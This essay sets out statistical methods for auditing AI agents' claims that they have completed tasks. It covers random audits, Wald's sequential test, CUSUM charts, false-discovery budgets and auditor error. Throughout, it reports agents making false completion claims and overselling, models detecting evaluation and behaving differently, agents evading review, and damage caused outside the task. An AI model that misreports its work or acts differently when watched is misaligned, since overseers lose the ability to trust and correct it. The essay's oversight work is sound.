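Suppose 7% of claims are false, roughly the share estimated for the tau2-bench agents, and a check costs $5. If an agent falsely reports that it has filed a support ticket correctly, fixing the mistake costs $40. Acting without a check then loses $2.80 per claim on average, so the check isn't worth making. If the agent falsely reports that it has copied some customer records and the company deletes the originals, the loss is $20,000. The average loss is then $1,400 per claim, and the company should check every time. A check is worth making when a false claim would lose the company more than $5/0.07, or about $71.

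The break-even loss depends on the type of task. It would be $42 for tau2-bench's retail tasks, where an estimated 12% of completion claims are false, and $1,250 for its telecom tasks, where an estimated 0.4% are false.

Most checks miss some false claims. Suppose a quick check costs $5 and misses 5% of them, a thorough check costs $30 and misses 0.5%, and both accept all sound work. The average cost per claim, including losses, is:

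| | Reversible action, $40 loss | Irreversible action, $20,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $2.80 | $1,400 |
| Quick check (alpha 5%) | $5.14 | $75 |
| Thorough check (alpha 0.5%) | $30.01 | $37 |

The thorough check is worth its extra $25 once the loss exceeds $25/(0.07 × 0.045), or about $7,900.

The same reasoning gives the largest alpha at which the overseer should act on a claim that has passed a check. Let *V* be the benefit of acting on sound work immediately instead of leaving it for a person. Acting pays on average only if *pαL* < (1 − *p*)*V*, so

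α < (1 − *p*)*V*/(*pL*).

If *V* is $50, alpha must be below 3.3% for the deletion. For the ticket, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so no check is needed. If 30% of claims were false, the limit for the deletion would fall to about 0.6%. When the agent can resubmit rejected work, the limit applies to all its attempts combined.

An overseer who follows this rule never checks the tickets and so won't notice if the false share rises. If that share exceeded 12.5%, checking every ticket at $5 each would be worthwhile. Audits keep the estimate of *p* up to date.

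### Drawing the sample

The overseer should choose claims for audit at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing whether developers' staff still understand work done by AI. It recommends choosing at least some of these audits at random or by stratified sampling (sampling separately within each group). Auditors can then examine risky work more often, provided they weight the results.

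For example, a company accepts 9,000 ticket claims and 1,000 deletion claims. It audits 90 ticket claims and finds 9 false, then audits 200 deletion claims and finds 4 false. The raw share of false claims is 13 out of 290, or 4.5%. But 10% of ticket claims and 2% of deletion claims appear to be false, so weighting these rates by the number of accepted claims of each type gives an estimate of 9.2%.

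A short run of clean audits can rule out only a high false share. If a share *r* of claims is false, the chance that *n* random audits are all clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, gives the number of clean results needed to bring this chance down to 1%:

| Rate to rule out | Clean results needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 90 |
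| 2% | 228 |
| 1% | 459 |

*Comprehension Audits* suggests 17 audits a quarter, which by the same formula gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the work is faulty. If only 1% is faulty, even 96 audits would find nothing 38% of the time.

Auditors also need to look for damage outside the task. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent passed all 32 runs of a change-request task but caused damage in 4 of them. An audit of one randomly chosen run would have missed the damage seven times out of eight. Many other tasks showed no damage in eight runs each, which is compatible with a damage rate as high as 37%.

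The agent must not be able to predict which claims will be audited. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite models that detected when they were being evaluated and may therefore behave differently in ordinary use. Random audits of real work reduce this problem. If the overseer draws the sample only after accepting the claims, the audited tasks look no different from the rest while the agent is working on them. An agent that always suspects it is being tested may still behave better than it otherwise would, but it can't limit that better behaviour to the audited tasks.

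However, real work may not include rare situations. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) warns that even extensive operating logs may not be enough for an accurate audit, and proposes also testing agents in selected situations. An agent may recognise these as tests, so auditors should report the test results separately from those of the random sample.

### Wald's sequential test

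The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for industrial quality control, lets auditors stop as soon as the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses. For example, an overseer who would be satisfied if 5% of accepted claims were false, but not if 10% were, could use it to decide between those two rates while tolerating a 5% chance of error in either direction.

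After each audit, the auditor divides the probability of the result if 10% of the agent's claims are false by its probability if 5% are, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running score. A false claim adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693, and a sound claim adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. The auditor concludes that the agent is unacceptable if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and acceptable if it reaches −2.94.

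If the first 55 audits find no false claims, the score reaches −2.97 and the agent passes. One false claim cancels about 13 sound ones, so an agent needs 69 audits to pass with one false claim and 83 with two. Five false claims in a row at the start would make the agent fail.

| True false share | Average number of audits |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 160 |
| 7% | About 250 |
| 10% | About 140 |

A test with a fixed sample and the same error rates would need roughly 300 audits. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error limits needs fewer audits on average than the sequential test when the true share equals one of the two hypothesised values. When the true share lies between them, the test takes longer, and at 7% it is almost equally likely to reach either verdict. An individual test can run well past 300 audits, so the overseer should set a maximum and treat a test still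 unfinished at that point as undecided.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to repeated trials to decide whether an agent's pass rate has fallen below a required level. These trials are tests run by developers, whereas an audit applies the same method to work already accepted.

The two hypotheses don't have to be single values. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) treats an audit as two competing tests, one from the model's side and one from the auditor's. It is meant for auditors who choose cases as they go and often examine only 10 to 50, which makes ordinary p-values unreliable.

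Wald's calculation assumes that audit results are independent. BSI's edition of the international standard *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* also assumes that faults occur independently, and advises counting an item with several related faults as one faulty item. Several false statements about one task should likewise count as one false claim. Faults can also be related across tasks. In the coding sessions that Transluce studied, one user accounted for 41 severe cases of agents evading review, almost half the total, possibly because that user had set unusually detailed review rules. Auditors could reduce this dependence by sampling at most one claim from each user or project.

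### Batches and worsening rates

The agent keeps working after Wald's test reaches a verdict. Manufacturers check a continuing supply of goods by *acceptance sampling*, in which they inspect part of each batch and then accept or reject the whole batch. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* explains that a plan starts from an acceptable quality level, at which most batches should pass, and must also protect the buyer from poor batches.

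Suppose an overseer audits 50 claims from each large weekly batch and accepts the batch if at most 4 are false. A batch with 5% false claims passes 90% of the time, compared with 43% for a batch with 10% false claims and 2% for one with 20%. The audit would therefore catch most batches with 20% false claims but often miss a doubling from 5% to 10%.

Acceptance sampling also specifies what to do after a bad result. *Attribute Sampling Plans* applies it to records of completed office work. If a sample contains too many faults, reviewers can inspect every item from that period and repair the faulty ones. An overseer could do the same with an agent's claims, but inspection comes too late for irreversible actions.

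Sample sizes grow as quality improves. In its standard on sequential plans, the international standards body ISO (2006) notes that ordinary plans can require impractically large samples for high-quality goods, and that some users then accept more errors or stop sampling. It recommends sequential plans because they have the smallest average sample size among plans with similar statistical properties.

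A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, introduced by E. S. Page in 1954, is used to detect changes over time. It can use the same scores as Wald's test, but the total never goes below zero. Without that rule, a year of mostly true claims could push an agent's total so low that the agent could then make many false claims before the chart raised an alarm.

If the alarm is set to trigger at a score of 3, an agent whose share of false completion claims stays at 5% sets off a false alarm about once every 1,300 audits. If the share rises to 10%, the alarm comes after about 110 audits on average, and if it rises to 20%, after about 30.

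The delay in weeks depends on how many claims the company audits. Suppose it accepts 2,000 claims a week and audits 20. It would take five and a half weeks to notice a rise in the rate of false claims from 5% to 10%, and would accept about 550 more false claims than usual in that time. With 100 audits a week, the number would be about 110. At $5 per audit and $40 per false claim, the extra audits cost $400 a week and save about $17,600 each time the rate doubles, so they pay for themselves if that happens at least once every 44 weeks. False alarms would come every 13 weeks instead of every 65, unless the company raised the alarm level.

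An overseer can use a confidence sequence to report the current rate of false claims without choosing two hypotheses in advance. After 10 false claims in 200 audits, an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%, while a 95% confidence sequence that weights all possible rates equally runs from about 1.3% to 12.3%. The sequence is less suitable for detecting a sudden change, because it assumes a constant rate and hundreds of old results can hide a recent increase.

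### After a model update

As in a pre-release evaluation, a favourable verdict applies only to the version tested, so each model update requires a new test. At 20 audits a week, a test that needs 160 audits takes eight weeks. If the provider releases a new version every six weeks, most tests will never finish.

Just after an update, the overseer can audit more heavily and require checks for irreversible actions. A CUSUM chart doesn't have to restart after an update, because its false-alarm rate holds as long as no version exceeds 5% false claims. Evidence of trouble can therefore accumulate across versions, even though evidence of reliability can't. After an alarm, the overseer has to find out which version caused it.

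*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests methods for detecting when a service secretly sends some requests to a different model. In simulations where 30% of requests went to a substitute, an e-process detected a differently sized model from the same family after an average of 28 queries and an unrelated model after 68. It detected both more than 99% of the time. When only the temperature differed, a setting that controls how random the output is, it detected the change within 200 queries in fewer than 1% of simulations. The overseer therefore can't rely on such a test to show that nothing has changed.

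### One error budget for many tests

A company with five agents and eight types of task has 40 combinations to assess. If all 40 were unacceptable and each test had a 5% chance of a wrong approval, the company would approve two on average. New agents and task types will bring more tests, so the company can't correct for this by dividing alpha by a known total number of tests.

An auditor could halve alpha with each test, as for an agent's repeated attempts, but alpha would be only 0.005% by the tenth test. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2023) explain in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* that the chance of detecting a real effect tends to zero as such a series continues.

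Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, proposed a less restrictive budget. Each test uses up some alpha, and each rejected null hypothesis restores some. Here, the null hypothesis is that an agent is unacceptable for a type of task, so rejecting it means approving the agent. The aim is to limit the share of approvals that are wrong, rather than to avoid every wrong approval. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the *false discovery rate*. Foster and Stine's method controls a closely related quantity, the expected number of wrong approvals divided by the expected number of all approvals.

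LORD, a later method, controls the false discovery rate itself when the tests are independent. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives its rule for the alpha of test *t* as

αₜ = γₜ*W*₀ + (α − *W*₀) × (the sum of γₜ₋ₛ over every earlier test *s* that led to a discovery).

*W*₀ is the starting budget, and the numbers γ₁, γ₂ and so on add up to 1 and determine how quickly the company uses it. Suppose α is 5%, *W*₀ is 2.5% and each γ is half the one before, starting at one-half. The first three tests have alphas of 1.25%, 0.63% and 0.31%. If the company approves an agent on the third test, the fourth has an alpha of 1.41%, with 0.16% from the original budget and 1.25% added by the approval. The company would therefore approve the fourth combination only if its e-process reached about 71, instead of the usual 20.

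Robertson and colleagues compare several methods on real data. In 172,328 tests of genetic effects from a database of mouse experiments, alpha-spending, which never earns alpha back, found 795 effects, while LORD++, an improved version of LORD, found 8,517. SAFFRON, which also estimates how many null hypotheses are true, found 14,268. But in STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial with seven treatment comparisons, LORD++ found no effective treatment, alpha-spending found one and SAFFRON found two.

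These methods work best with more than about 1,000 tests, so a company with 40 combinations may do better by setting a maximum number of tests and dividing alpha among them. Most of the guarantees also require independent tests. Two agents built on the same model may fail in the same ways, so simple alpha-spending is safer for them because it remains valid however the tests are related.

Audits can also reveal whether an earlier approval was right, which is information these methods normally lack. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) studies how to use such feedback to detect more real effects while still controlling errors.

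### When auditors make mistakes

Auditors miss some false claims and wrongly flag some sound ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of false claims that an auditor flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound claims that the auditor passes. The corrected false share is

(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If auditors flag 10% of claims as false, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the corrected share of false claims is 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. In 1,000 audits, they would flag about 53 of the 67 false claims and 47 of the 933 sound ones, so nearly half of the flags would be wrong.

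When most claims are sound, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the corrected share substantially. If specificity were 97% instead of 95%, the corrected share would be 9.1%, and if it were 93%, the share would be 4.1%. The company therefore needs experts to re-examine a random sample of both flagged and passed claims. Re-examining only the flagged ones would not show how many false claims the auditors missed.

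Auditor error also increases the number of audits Wald's test needs. These auditors flag 8.75% of claims when 5% are false and 12.5% when 10% are false, and the flagged rates are harder to tell apart than the true ones. After the auditor recalculates the scores for the flagged rates, an agent needs 71 clean audits in a row to pass instead of 55. An agent with 5% false claims needs about 380 audits on average instead of 160. An overseer who kept the original scores would fail many acceptable agents.

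In Transluce's study of coding sessions, a judge model, Claude Opus 5, scored every session against a written rubric. Whenever it labelled a case severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best argument that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to overturn the label. This second review removes false alarms but can't recover severe cases that the judge missed. Transluce also found that omissions were harder to detect than active misconduct, because the judge had to check the whole transcript to establish that something was missing.

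The definition of a fault can matter even more than these errors. Counting all overselling, not just severe cases, raises the rate Transluce reports from 1.8% to 34.7% in the public sessions and from 0.1% to 5.7% in its own staff's sessions. An overseer should set the definition before the first audit, since the same sessions could easily pass a 5% limit under one definition and fail it under the other.

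When even a careful auditor can't tell whether a claim is true, the company can use evidence from live experiments. Cho and colleagues tried their e-value method on changes that Claude Opus and Claude Haiku made to speed up NetworkX, an open-source package. They note that companies already use tests based on e-values to decide whether to release software, so some of the necessary tools exist.

### What has been tried on AI systems

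| Rule | Where people have used or tested it |
|---|---|
| Wald's test | Repeated trials of agents (*AgentAssay*) and detection of substituted models |
| E-processes | Detection of substituted models, and software releases |
| E-values for each decision | Coding agents' changes to one software package (Cho and colleagues) |
| False discovery control | Automated searches for unexpected model behaviour |
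| Acceptance sampling | Manufactured goods and office records |
| CUSUM charts | Industrial quality control |
| Review by a model with a rubric | Past coding sessions (Transluce) |

None of these studies applied a sequential rule to a continuing stream of accepted completion claims, so this use is still a proposal by analogy. The closest statistical work addresses different problems. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON to limit false findings about how a change has affected a model, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values for a similar purpose. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) presents such methods as a safeguard against automated systems that make too many false discoveries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing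 with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops sequential fairness tests for outside auditors with restricted access to a deployed system.

Transluce's review is closer to the subject, but it measured past behaviour from transcripts and had no rule for when to act. Its judge couldn't see the full code and sometimes had to rely on users' reactions.

Rao and colleagues found that organisations lack trusted standards for monitoring deployed AI. Their report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants asked how often to monitor, how large a change should trigger action and who should be responsible. The report also notes that correct answers can arrive late, cost a lot or never become available, and that some staff can't keep up with the volume of work. It doesn't recommend an audit rate or an alarm level.

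A company can test a rule before relying on it by applying it to past claims whose outcomes are already known. It could keep the claims in their original order, add extra false ones from a chosen date onward, and count how many audits it takes to trigger the alarm. Repeating the test without the added claims would show how often the rule raises a false alarm on the company's own work, where faults may come in clusters that the standard calculations don't account for.
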